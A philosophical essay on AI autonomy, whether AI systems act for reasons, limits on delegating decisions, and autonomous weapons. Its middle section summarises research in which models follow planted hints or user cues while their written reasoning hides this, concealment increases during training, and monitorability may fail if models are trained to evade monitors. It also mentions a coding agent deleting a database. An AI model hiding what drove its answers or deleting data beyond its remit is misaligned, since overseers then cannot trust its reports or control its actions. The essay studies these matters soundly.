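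It also loses a distinction that engineers need. As Bächle describes it, an automated system follows detailed rules that people wrote in advance, while an autonomous one finds patterns in unfamiliar data and adapts to situations nobody specified. An engineer who thinks of her coding agent as merely automated may leave the database unprotected because she expects the agent to stop at a failed login. There is also no reason to think "automated system" is a neutral label. It was one of the ten terms Langer and colleagues tested, and they suspected it would sound less advanced than "artificial intelligence".

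Gransche agrees that "automated" would often be more accurate but doubts that anyone can now enforce it, since the metaphors are everywhere. He is equally doubtful about scare quotes and the prefix "quasi-". He and several colleagues had earlier kept "autonomy" and divided it into three types. Operational autonomy is choosing particular means, such as how hard to brake; strategic autonomy is choosing a route; and normative autonomy is choosing whether to make the trip and for what purpose. They regard only normative autonomy as autonomy in the literal sense, and think people can delegate the other two to machines. They used the word for all three so that philosophers and engineers could keep talking to each other.

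Bent proposes the term "agenticness" and avoids "agency" because of its philosophical connotations. To count as an agent, a system must have a lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals over several steps, and keep track of state between interactions, which excludes simple chatbots. Bent then grades agents on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, coherence over time, learning, and autonomy. A standard robot vacuum cleaner scores fairly well on autonomy because it returns to its charger by itself, but poorly on learning because it never gets better at cleaning. The goals may come from outside or inside the system, so an agent doesn't need goals of its own under this definition.

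A profile like this gives a buyer more information than the word "agent" alone. But people outside the field may hear "agentic" as just the adjective for "agent" and draw the same conclusions as before. Bent also mentions two terms from the policy writer Richard Whitt that address a different confusion. "Agenticity" is how far a system can achieve complex goals with little supervision, and "agentiality" is how far it is actually authorised to represent its user. The words are ugly and too easy to mix up, but they distinguish being able to delete a database from having the right to delete it.

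The remaining proposal is to keep "autonomous" but always say in what respect and under what conditions, as Gottschalk-Mazouz's schema requires. This would also answer one of Tollon's doubts about the engineering sense. Following Richard Alterman, he points out that developers prepare a system, run it, find an error and prepare it again, so its success is partly theirs and it is unclear when it was working independently. If the claim is only that the agent edited code for six hours last night without anyone stepping in, the developers' earlier work on it doesn't make that claim false.

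Tesla eventually did something similar, replacing "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which puts the most important condition in the name. Tesla had already told drivers about supervision in its disclosures, but that wasn't enough for it to keep the old name. A condition seems to help most when it is built into the claim, so that people can't repeat one without the other.

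There is still some reason to keep the word. Bächle notes that everybody recognises "autonomous", or thinks they do, so engineers, politicians and philosophers can use it to discuss the same machines. Two engineers who share a definition gain little from a longer phrase, but a claimant who reads that "an autonomous agent" has stopped her payment doesn't know that definition. She needs to find out what the office believes about her and whom she can ask.

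## Whether present AI systems act for reasons

In 2021 the philosophers Bert Heinrichs and Sebastian Knell argued that AI systems had not entered the space of reasons. They argued that an AI system undertakes no commitment to justify its outputs, so it makes no claims, and people should regard it as a very sophisticated tool. They thought some outputs misleadingly appear to be claims because of how people use them. A woman who expects to like a novel because Amazon recommended it uses the recommendation as a premise, much as Tom put his brushes away because of what Nadia told him. A doctor may cite a diagnostic program's result as evidence, as she would cite a thermometer reading, but she has to defend the diagnosis herself.

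Their examples were online recommendations, a program that plays Go and one that classifies photographs of skin lesions. They pointed out that a customer can discuss last month's novel with a bookseller but can hardly do so with a recommender system. Language models have removed that difference, because a customer can now ask a chatbot why it suggested the novel, object that she found the author's last book dull, and get an answer that takes account of her objection.

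Heinrichs and Knell also argued from the complexity of neural networks. If nobody can check how a network reached its output, a doctor who depends on it can't give the reasons she owes her patient. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, replies that the extreme complexity of deep neural networks doesn't stop AI systems from qualifying as rational agents. He also draws on Brandom, and holds that any system that can play the game of asking for and offering reasons belongs in the space of reasons. He seems right about complexity, since people learn a judge's reasons by asking her, even though nobody can read them off her neurons.

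The remaining premise is that AI systems don't undertake commitments. Heinrichs and Knell allowed that later systems might, and admitted that nobody knew exactly what ability this would require. When programs couldn't answer questions, that inability was good evidence that they undertook no commitments. Programs can now answer, so the premise needs other support. Marchettoni's condition also needs to be more specific, since "can play the game" might mean producing suitable moves or being bound by them.

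### Four requirements

Suppose a caseworker stops a woman's benefit and tells her it is because she has an undeclared job. We expect four things of the caseworker. She should be able to *give reasons*, which includes answering objections. She should be *moved by those reasons*, meaning she stopped the payment because of the job and not because she disliked the woman's accent. She should *keep her commitments over time*, so if she concedes on Monday that the job belongs to somebody else with the same name, she can't demand repayment because of it on Thursday. And she should *bear sanctions*, meaning she has something to lose if she made the job up.

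Adults usually meet all four, at least roughly, so we seldom need to tell them apart. To act for a reason, a person may only need to be moved by it. A man who can't speak can still leave a building because he smells smoke. Answerability requires more, because there is little point in demanding a justification from someone who can't give one or who won't be held to it afterwards.

### Giving reasons

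Language models give reasons fluently. Brandom excluded the thermometer because it can't tell what follows from its reading or what would be evidence for it. A current chatbot can produce good answers to both questions, but a payment program that only outputs a score can't.

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, grants that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when users press them, but he denies that they assert anything. His argument starts from the difference between following a rule and merely conforming to one, which Sellars also drew. Developers train a model to predict likely sequences of words, so in Sambrotta's view it masters statistical patterns and not the norms that make one claim a reason for another. He calls its outputs simulations of assertion, or "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions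 although nobody has taken on the commitments that come with asserting something.

Sambrotta rejects the view that a chatbot asserts things on someone's behalf, as a spokesman does, because in an ordinary chat it is hard to say whose behalf that would be. He also rejects the view that chatbots are partway towards assertion, like small children learning to talk. He objects that a child partly grasps the right norms, whereas a model responds to norms of a different kind. He is more sympathetic to the idea that users are playing make-believe, treating the text as if a responsible speaker had produced it.

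His objection to the spokesman account depends on the setting. If a benefits office has a model draft its letters, the claimant knows that the office is telling her she has a job. The model is the office's means of making that claim, as one would expect on the tool view.

The fact that developers first trained a language model to predict the next word does not show that predicting words is all it does. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call this inference the "redescription fallacy". It ignores later training for other purposes, such as giving helpful answers, and confuses the task that shaped a system with a full description of what the system can do. For example, to continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, a model has to produce "are", although the nearest noun is singular. When researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's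 internal activity, the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. It had evidently been using that information, which is more than a record of which words tend to appear side by side.

Sambrotta could accept all this and still say that using grammatical number does not amount to recognising a norm. But his case would then depend mainly on how people treat the learner, not on statistics. Developers correct models too, often by having people rate their answers. Sambrotta regards this as calibration, because people who correct a child also treat her as answerable for what she said. But parents start correcting children well before the children can answer for much, so it matters whether the correction eventually commits the learner to anything.

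### Being moved by reasons

Sandis's distinction between reasons why something happens and reasons for which someone acts is difficult to apply to a program that can talk, because what it says may have little to do with what produced its behaviour. Many current models write out reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. This text is *faithful* if it reports what influenced the answer. Researchers test for faithfulness by planting a hint and checking whether the text mentions it.

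Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran such a test on 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions without help. It then answered them again with hints that favoured a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switched to C, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Another model then read the chain of thought and judged whether it acknowledged depending on the hint. The faithfulness rate is

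$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

The best-known earlier study, by Chen and colleagues in 2025, found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Young's rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8%. Young suggests that the hints were blunter this time, that the company may have updated the model, and that the judge applied a broader standard. Two scoring methods applied to the same 10,276 influenced answers gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. A single percentage from such a study therefore depends on the wording of the hints and the choice of judge as well as the model.

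Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

In the newest results, from October 2026, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including the leading American companies' GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions that each model could usually answer correctly. Their paper, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, compares two kinds of hint. The simple hint stated a wrong answer in a tag beside the question, while the complex hint required the model to calculate the wrong answer. For example, if A stands for 0, B for 1 and so on, "(X + D) mod 4" means the remainder after dividing 23 + 3 by 4, which is 2, so the hint points to option C.

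All eleven models followed the simple hints more often than chance would explain, and often did so without acknowledging it. They chose the hinted option without acknowledging the hint more often than they chose the same option when given no hint. The difference was 3 percentage points in the least affected models and 38 in GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but it almost always showed its calculation.

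These results suggest that the written reasoning sometimes helps produce the answer. Nearly every model could solve the complex hints when it wrote out the steps, while many failed when they had to answer at once. Models also tended to write out steps they could have skipped. Dhoot and colleagues think training may have instilled this habit, and warn that it could disappear if developers trained models to get past a monitor. They also can't tell whether a model ignored a complex hint because it failed to solve the hint or because writing the hint out made the model less likely to follow it.

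A hint in the user's own message is a rather easy case. Agents get much of their information from files, emails and databases. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with clues to the user's own leanings. They then checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. If $f$ is the share of answers that follow the clue, and $v$ is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision, the share that follow it silently is

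$$u = f(1 - v)$$

If half the answers follow the clue and 40% of those record the decision, then 30% of all answers follow the clue without recording that decision. In all 15 models, $v$ was lower when the clue came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. It was also lower when the model had to infer the user's leanings from material such as a string of emails than when a summary stated them. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between clues from tools and clues in the user's message. A benefits office whose agent reads claimants' files would be working under the conditions in which $v$ was lower.

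Gema and colleagues measured what the text records, not whether the text caused the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) mentions research on models' internal activity, which found that some models settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning as a kind of performance. Together with the results on complex hints, this suggests that written reasoning can either help produce the answer or merely accompany it, and that a reader can't always tell which from the text.

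A model that conceals a hint may still have been moved by a reason. An expert's opinion is a reason to choose C, so a model that switches to C because of it is responding to something that could justify the choice, even if the model's account of its choice is false. These experiments don't show whether the model *takes* the opinion to favour C, as Sandis would require.

People also misreport their reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had affected their choice when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by picking a plausible cause rather than by observing what went on in their minds.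 Psychologists call a sincere but invented explanation a confabulation.

Dhoot and colleagues saw something similar when they compared successive training stages of one open model, OLMo-3. At an early stage, the model often worked out the correct answer, noted that the planted one was different, and gave the planted one anyway, in one case adding "but I'm not sure why". At the next stage, it followed hints less often, in 15% of cases compared with 19%, but concealed doing so more often. It tended to produce a new derivation that ended at the planted answer.

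The planted-hint test has the same design as the stocking experiment. In both, researchers vary something that shifts the choice and check whether the explanation mentions it. If failing such a test showed that someone doesn't act for reasons, it would show that the shoppers didn't either. The percentages don't show whether people or models do worse, because their tasks were quite different. It seems that current models are sometimes moved by the reasons they give, and that the best evidence for this comes from problems they can't solve without writing out the steps.

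### Keeping commitments

A shopper who learns about the experiment can admit that her explanation was wrong, and her friends can remind her that she did the next time she praises the stockings. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, looked for this kind of revision in a November 2025 conversation with Claude Sonnet. He asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude argued for regulation instead of a ban, saying that adults should be free to choose their relationships and that AI companions can give isolated people "genuine comfort".

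In the first of two probes, Muhammad asked Claude to reconsider its answer using the terms "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude adopted the terms and described serious harms, but it kept the same conclusion and compared AI companions to social media, which governments regulate without banning. Muhammad objects that if companies exploit lonely people to make money, the earlier appeal to free choice is much weaker, and the new answer did not fix this weakness.

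In the other probe, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies show AI companions increasing social withdrawal and worsening mental health. Claude acknowledged "significant tension" with its earlier claims and called prohibition "more defensible" if the harm was severe, but it did not say outright that the claim about comfort had been false. Muhammad concludes that the model described how a rational speaker would revise her view but did not quite revise its own.

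One transcript can show very little, since it covers three answers from one model on one topic, and the same model might have answered differently on another day. It's also debatable whether Claude's second reply was a failure. Muhammad had made up the studies for the test, and a careful person who hears about imaginary evidence might well answer "if that were so, a ban would be easier to defend". Muhammad concedes that his standard is strict and that plenty of people would hedge in the same way.

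He answers the comparison with people without relying on the transcript. When a person hedges or contradicts herself, others can return to what she said and hold her to the correction from then on. He doesn't think Claude is bound in any robust sense by the line of thought a reader finds in its three answers, because the reader supplies most of the continuity.

Young's experiment offers some indirect support. One hint was a false claim that the model had already answered the question in an earlier conversation and had chosen a particular wrong option. Models sometimes switched to that option, and they acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in only 35.5% of those cases, the lowest rate for any of the five hints that consisted of added text. A person can also be wrong about what she said last week, but she usually has some memory to check such a claim against.

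A developer could make a model's behaviour more consistent by giving it a file of its past statements and instructing it to respect them. People keep diaries for much the same purpose. But this would leave open what the commitments belong to. The same model may be conducting thousands of conversations at once and defending opposite views in two of them. If a user extracts a concession in one conversation, it isn't obvious whether this binds the model, that conversation or the company's product. Models can keep track of their concessions reasonably well within a single conversation, but across conversations they depend on someone else to keep the record and decide what it applies to.

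### Bearing sanctions

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that a model's outputs have no standing until people take them up and decide whether they count as claims, reasons or mistakes. Only people enforce the standards of correctness, and only people are accountable. Better models won't change any of this, Fenoglio argues. On this account, undertaking a commitment means being in a position where others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements, and where you bear the consequences. No test of behaviour could establish that a system is in that position. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could put one there.

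This makes standing depend heavily on uptake, which doesn't fit people very well, since a claimant keeps her standing even when officials refuse to listen. Fenoglio therefore needs another difference between the claimant and a model whose output nobody reads. The account also fits words better than actions. When the PocketOS agent deleted the database, the deletion took effect without anyone interpreting or accepting it.

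Sanctions may supply the missing difference, since the claimant can lose her money or reputation if she lies. A company can withdraw an agent's password, retrain it or switch it off, but these measures resemble recalibrating a thermometer unless the loss matters to the agent. Losing a password probably doesn't matter to a coding agent, even if the agent produces an apology. Sambrotta agrees that a speaker must be open to sanction, but he thinks assertion also requires responding to norms as norms. A dog may stop barking when its owner scolds it, for example, without withdrawing a claim.

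Current AI systems fail this requirement more clearly than the other three, and it depends the least on how clever a system is. A junior clerk who is far less articulate than these systems meets it from her first day at work.

### Whether agency has to come first

Formosa and colleagues think that a current AI system, with its pre-set objectives, lacks even the agency of a bacterium trying to stay alive. Full autonomy would also require the system to set its own goals, choose among worthwhile options, and examine and revise its values. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man trapped in a pit, who cannot direct his own life because he can decide only whether to drink his drop of water now or later.

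Some of this describes older chat programs better than current agents. Formosa and colleagues write that language models respond mechanically and don't adapt to new contexts, but a coding agent can run a test, find that its repair failed and try another. Their point about goals applies better to current agents, since the engineer still decided that the booking service needed repair. But the bacterium didn't choose its goal either, because evolution gave it one. If the bacterium is still an agent, it must be for another reason, perhaps that its survival depends on what it does.

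Some writers compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because others impose the systems' values through training and the systems can't critically revise them. The comparison is a good argument against calling these systems autonomous in the personal sense, but a poor argument that they don't act for reasons. A woman whose family raised her to obey may never have questioned whether she should, but when she hides her wages from her husband to feed her children, she has a reason and can say what it is.

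## Arguments for keeping some decisions with people

Several philosophers and lawyers think some decisions should stay with people however good machines become. They need a reason that still holds as machines improve, so they can't rely on the common objection that a machine isn't good enough at the decision. Their main opponents think results are what matter.

### Deferring to a better machine

Millar and Kerr, in *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, make the case for deferring to machines. They wrote after IBM's Watson program beat two human champions at the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, and they expected its successors to diagnose patients. They call a machine an expert if strong evidence shows that it consistently does a well-defined set of expert tasks better, on average, than the average human expert. They don't require the machine to explain itself well, because they regard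 explaining as only one of many ways to show expertise.

Their argument starts from evidence-based practice, which requires doctors to choose whatever the best available evidence favours. A doctor who prescribes the less effective of two drugs has to defend her choice. In the same way, evidence that a machine diagnoses better than doctors is a reason to let it diagnose. A hospital that lets its doctors overrule the machine then has to defend that policy, because more of its patients will be misdiagnosed and some will die as a result. Decker asks whether doctors must justify departing from an AI tool's recommendation, and on this argument they clearly must.

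Suppose a doctor and a machine disagree about an emergency patient and nobody has time to compare their reasons. The doctor will sometimes be right, but Millar and Kerr call this moral luck because she couldn't have known beforehand which times those would be. They imagine a machine that is right nine times in ten and a person who is right seven times in ten. If the two make their mistakes independently, then out of 100 patients, only the machine will be right for about 27 and only the doctor for about 7. A hospital that always sides with the doctor will therefore make about 20 fewer correct diagnoses than one that always sides with the machine.

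This assumes that she can't tell the seven cases where she should overrule the machine from the 27 where she shouldn't. But she may have smelled alcohol on a patient's breath when nobody had entered it in the record. If she correctly overrules the machine in four of the seven cases, and wrongly in two of the 27, then 92 patients get the right diagnosis, two more than if she had always deferred. Millar and Kerr reply that experts who disagree usually both think the evidence is clearly on their side, so her confidence is a poor guide. That seems right, but the hospital can track how often her overrides are correct. If they help, evidence-based practice favours allowing them.

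Machine diagnosis has improved greatly since Watson. In June 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that a system built around OpenAI's o3 model solved up to 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 doctors who tried some of the same cases averaged about 20%. The doctors could not look anything up or ask a colleague, and few doctors ever see such puzzling cases. A month later, OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health reported on nearly 40,000 ordinary visits in Nairobi. Clinicians whose software warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than colleagues without it, and they still made the final decisions. The Microsoft result is the kind of evidence Millar and Kerr had in mind, though it comes from an artificial test. The Nairobi result supports using a machine as an adviser, but does not show whether patients would have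 done even better if the machine had decided.

### Ends and means

The German robotics group recommended in 2001 that people continue to set the goals. One argument for this is that someone must be accountable for the goal of a piece of work, and only a person can be. If a machine chose the goal, nobody would be accountable for it, so machines should choose only the means. Millar and Kerr's evidence can't refute this argument, because a track record measures success at reaching a goal that someone has already chosen.

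In an automated car, the division of decisions seems clear. Sven Nyholm points out in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that the traveller picks the destination, and designers and lawmakers set the goals for safety and traffic rules.

Vague goals make it much harder to separate ends from means. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, discuss how hard people find it to state an objective precisely enough to rule out results they would hate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. An engineer who asks her agent to make the booking service "more reliable" hasn't said whether it may become slower, and whoever decides that is deciding part of her goal. Parliament's goal for the benefits office is also incomplete. No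 real system pays everyone who is entitled and nobody else, so someone must decide how many rightful payments it is acceptable to stop for each wrongful one caught. A program that sets this rate is deciding part of the end, even if everyone involved thought of the rate as a means.

Russell's remedy is to build machines that try to find out what people want and remain uncertain about it, which gives them an incentive to ask before acting. Wright and Sparks think this is an improvement but doesn't go far enough, because people sometimes want things that aren't good. The two want machines that can assess which ends are worth adopting. This need not conflict with the German group's position, because a machine could object to a goal without having the right to replace it, just as a clerk can. The line between ends and means therefore works badly for dividing up tasks but better as a rule about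 authority, under which people can see how a machine has interpreted a vague goal and can change the interpretation.

### Describing and evaluating

In *What machines shouldn't do*, Scott Robbins argues that people who worry about keeping control of machines have skipped the question of what machines should do in the first place. He thinks people should not delegate evaluative outputs to them. On this view, a camera system might describe a man as carrying a knife, but it should not evaluate whether he is dangerous.

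A natural argument for keeping some decisions with people is that they should delegate only outputs they can check. Anyone can check a factual claim, such as whether a man had a knife. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of attempts to make machines behave morally, contrasts such machines with thermostats, which engineers can evaluate by objective, measurable criteria. It isn't even clear what should guide the choice of a standard for a machine that counsels suicidal people or estimates whether an offender will reoffend. Wide agreement won't settle that choice, since people in much of the world agreed that slavery was acceptable until about a century and a half ago. Schneier, in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, similarly expects AI to surpass people at fact-based tasks but sees a lasting role for people where values conflict, as they do over immigration.

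The survey warns against exaggerating the practical problem, because designers can often test a machine against narrower requirements for a particular field. A more serious objection is that a description can have the same effect as an evaluation. Suppose the benefits system reports only the probability that a claimant has undeclared income, and the office stops payments whenever that probability is above 80%. The machine only describes the claimant, because the office made its evaluation once, in advance and for everybody. A claimant with a reported probability of 83% is no better off than if the system had called her payment "unjustified". People's evaluations are also hard to check, yet nobody proposes to stop people making them. Robbins's distinction is a good way to find the outputs whose standards a person ought to set and defend, but a ban based on it is easy to evade.

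### Activities that need a person

Sadjad Soltanzadeh's *Strictly Human* (2022) recommends studying human activities before studying the systems that might take them over. Each activity has overall goals, norms that govern it, and steps that people take to reach the goals while following the norms. A machine can often take over steps, but if the goal or a norm requires a human participant, replacing that person with a machine ends the activity rather than improving it. A son who sends a robot to sit with his dying mother hasn't visited her, though the robot may give her some company. Similarly, a robot could not win the women's Olympic 100 metres final, even if it ran faster than any woman alive.

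The argument survives Millar and Kerr's challenge because it holds however good the robot becomes. But it shows only that an activity would end, and people may not mind. A shop that replaces its tailor with a machine no longer sells hand-sewn suits, but most customers are content with the machine-made ones. A government might likewise replace jury trials with a procedure that convicted fewer innocent people, under a new name. Anyone who objected would have to explain what was valuable about the trial. Part of its value is probably that the accused could argue with the people about to judge her.

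### A reason that someone can challenge

An office that stops a woman's benefit uses power over her without her agreement. It owes her a justification from someone she can challenge and hold accountable for the answer. Nobody can yet hold an AI system accountable for its answers, so the office has to make a person responsible for the decision.

Lawyers debate a related claim, that people have a right to a human decision. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, describes two camps. Humanists argue that AI is too opaque to give people the explanation they are entitled to. Machinists reply with what Cox calls the Better Decision Argument, that the principles behind the supposed right entitle people only to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Cox sees reason to doubt the humanists' argument about explanation.

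The claimant's argument doesn't depend on opacity, but it must answer the machinists' reply. Suppose caseworkers wrongly stop five payments in every hundred they review and a program wrongly stops two. With the program, three more households keep their money, which is a strong reason to use it. The other two still need someone to hear them. If the office can tell them only that its system is usually right, that is equally true for the people it treated correctly. Millar and Kerr describe the same difficulty in their hospital example and call it a paradox. Evidence-based reasoning leads the hospital to rely on a machine, but when a patient comes to harm, the hospital may have no evidence to explain that diagnosis except the machine's past success.

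The office can largely meet both demands by letting the program stop payments and appointing an official who knows the actual reason for each decision and has the power to reverse it. Some officials will then give money back to claimants who are persuasive but not entitled to it. Someone who thinks power requires an answerable person must accept a few more mistakes of that kind, though the argument doesn't establish how many.

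### Killing for the right reasons

A soldier can't demand a justification from whoever is about to shoot him, so opponents of autonomous weapons have looked for other arguments. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two of the best known in 2015. The philosopher John Danaher restates the first in *Should we stop killer robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015): a weapon could exercise moral judgment only if people could reduce such judgment to a list of principles, and since people can't do that, a weapon can't exercise moral judgment. McDowell had defended the second premise in 1979, arguing that however subtle the rules are, applying them mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Danaher doubts the first premise, because a machine can learn from sample cases without anyone listing the principles. Language models have made that reply much stronger, since nobody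 wrote rules for most of the moral questions they now discuss.

The other argument does not depend on how the weapon works:

1. Taking a life in war is fully right only if whoever decides to take it acts for the right reasons.
2. A weapon does not act for reasons.
3. So something is wrong with letting a weapon decide to take a life, even if it chooses targets as well as a good soldier would.

Purves and his colleagues support the first premise with imagined soldiers. One kills only legitimate targets, but out of racial hatred. Another is a sociopath who obeys the laws of war although moral reasons mean nothing to him. Most people would be uneasy about an army that recruited such men on purpose. The second premise depends on whether machines have reasons, and the case that they do is far weaker for a weapon with a narrow targeting program than for a chatbot.

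Garry Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, replies that real soldiers don't always act for the right reasons either. He thinks a weapon is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act well, because it can't act for the wrong reasons. Only ideal soldiers would be better in this respect, and even then the weapon might save more lives. Danaher gives a case in which a soldier with sound moral judgment picks the wrong target 20% of the time and a weapon without any does so 5% of the time. Over a hundred attacks, choosing the soldier for the sake of better motives would mean hitting 15 more wrong targets. Purves and his colleagues accept that a large enough difference could outweigh their objection, which they regard as a strong reason against such weapons rather than an absolute prohibition.

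Supporters of autonomous weapons compare them with the soldiers armies actually have. According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin asks only that a machine perform better than the average soldier, and bases his low estimate of that average largely on a 2006 US Army medical study from Iraq, in which troops admitted committing war crimes and not knowing what counted as one. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), Riesen argues similarly against a ban, at least for now. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues object in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) that Riesen relies on weapons that reliably obey the laws of war without explaining how anyone would confirm that they do. The objection is fair, because nobody can run trials of a war as they can of a drug.

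Other critics consider what a soldier may demand of his enemy. Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, argues that autonomous weapons fail to respect the humanity of the people they kill, though he doesn't think his other criticisms rule out every constrained use. Jenkins and Purves replied, in an article also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), that the supposed difference from accepted weapons is illusory, since a cruise missile conveys no more respect than a robot. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, later tried to find a real difference. They suggest that people who join an army give up their right not to be attacked, but only in relation to human attackers. If so, sending a machine violates the right they kept, however accurate the machine is. But no soldier negotiated this arrangement, and it's hard to say why it should exclude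 robots and allow landmines, which also kill people nobody picked out.

Simpson and Müller (2016) defend killer robots in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. Their central question is whether the weapons distribute the risks of war fairly, not simply how many lives they save. A robot that protected its own side's troops by exposing more civilians to harm would fail that test even if fewer people died overall.

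Governments haven't agreed on what a ban on autonomous weapons would cover. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes Norway, which in 2017 used "fully autonomous" for weapons that search for, identify and attack targets without an operator intervening. The Dutch definition included a human decision to deploy the weapon, made on the understanding that nobody could stop the attack once it had begun. A person therefore decides to attack, but the weapon selects whom or what it hits.

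In November 2026, the 128 parties to the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons met in Geneva. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Russia blocked formal negotiations, and talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*, adds that more than 100 states had wanted a new law, but the convention works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations.

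### Two meanings of "fully"

Some AI researchers want a limit that applies well beyond weapons. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank systems by how much control the AI model has over what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths, chooses which tools to use and how, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They call a system fully autonomous if it can do this "beyond predefined constraints".

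Adewumi and colleagues use an older scale with three levels. A system at the first level achieves objectives that someone has set, one at the second adapts to changes in its environment, and one at the third develops its own objectives. Full autonomy means operating at the third level without responsible human oversight.

A system can therefore be fully autonomous by one paper's definition but not by the other's. The engineer's coding agent writes and runs new code every night, which puts it at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' table, although she could reply that it stays within the limits she set. It works towards her goal, so it doesn't reach Adewumi and colleagues' third level. An agent that invented its own goals but could only use a fixed set of tools would reach that third level but not the top of Mitchell and colleagues' table.

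Mitchell and colleagues examine values such as safety, privacy and efficiency, and find that many risks grow as users give up control. For instance, an agent that can write its own code can create security holes that its developers didn't foresee. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. They list some benefits that grow with autonomy too, including help for users and sometimes efficiency, but find no clear benefit in the last step to full autonomy. This conclusion depends on weighing risks against benefits, so a large enough benefit or a good enough safeguard could change it.

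Adewumi and colleagues give twelve arguments against full autonomy, ranging from human extinction to lost jobs, and reject any time limit on their conclusion. Part of that conclusion is true by definition, because they count a system as fully autonomous only if it lacks responsible oversight, and few people would defend irresponsible oversight. They leave developers and others to work out what responsible oversight requires in each use. They also answer six counterarguments, including Hooker and Kim's claim that a truly autonomous agent would have to be ethical. They reply that people are autonomous and still fight wars. But Hooker and Kim use "autonomous" in Kant's sense, and wars show only that people with personal autonomy often fail to exercise moral autonomy.

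### What the arguments rule out

Soltanzadeh's argument excludes machines from activities that need a human participant, as long as people want the activity itself and not just its product. The argument from justification rules out giving a machine the final decision about people who are subject to someone's power, even if the machine made fewer mistakes than any official. The argument about ends rules out letting a machine set a goal that nobody can later revise. All three arguments limit machines' authority but allow machines to do almost any amount of the work.

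Skerker and colleagues' argument would forbid a whole class of weapons if soldiers give up their immunity only to human beings, but that premise needs more support than it has. The argument from right reasons, the worry about evaluation and the case against full autonomy are grounds for demanding much better evidence before handing a decision to a machine, and in principle enough evidence could meet that demand.

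The argument from justification is harder to apply to killing because a death can't be undone, whereas an official who finds that a payment was wrongly stopped can restore it. A commander can still owe a court or the victim's family an answer for the attack, but she can give one only if she knew enough about what the weapon would attack before she launched it.

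## Judging case by case whether a decision may pass to a machine

A few limits on what people may hand to machines apply in every setting. They do not cover most of the decisions people consider handing over, so someone has to judge those case by case.

Decker, in Gless and Seelmann, argues that nobody can judge whether a decision may pass to a machine by examining the machine alone. A robot is one of several alternative means to an end, some of which aren't technical. A homeowner could scrape the rust off a balcony railing with a nail file, or mow a tiny front garden with a ride-on mower. Both tools would work, but both would be silly choices because of the time, effort, energy or waste involved. How much these matter depends on the job and its circumstances, which Decker calls the context of action.

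A carmaker can build a factory hall around its robots, keep strangers out and train everyone who works there. A railway station can't remove its platform edges, stairs and hurrying passengers to suit a cleaning robot. Even a floor that suits the robot must not be slippery for people. Whether software is suitable also depends on where it is used. A coding agent may be fine on a practice project but unsuitable on a live database.

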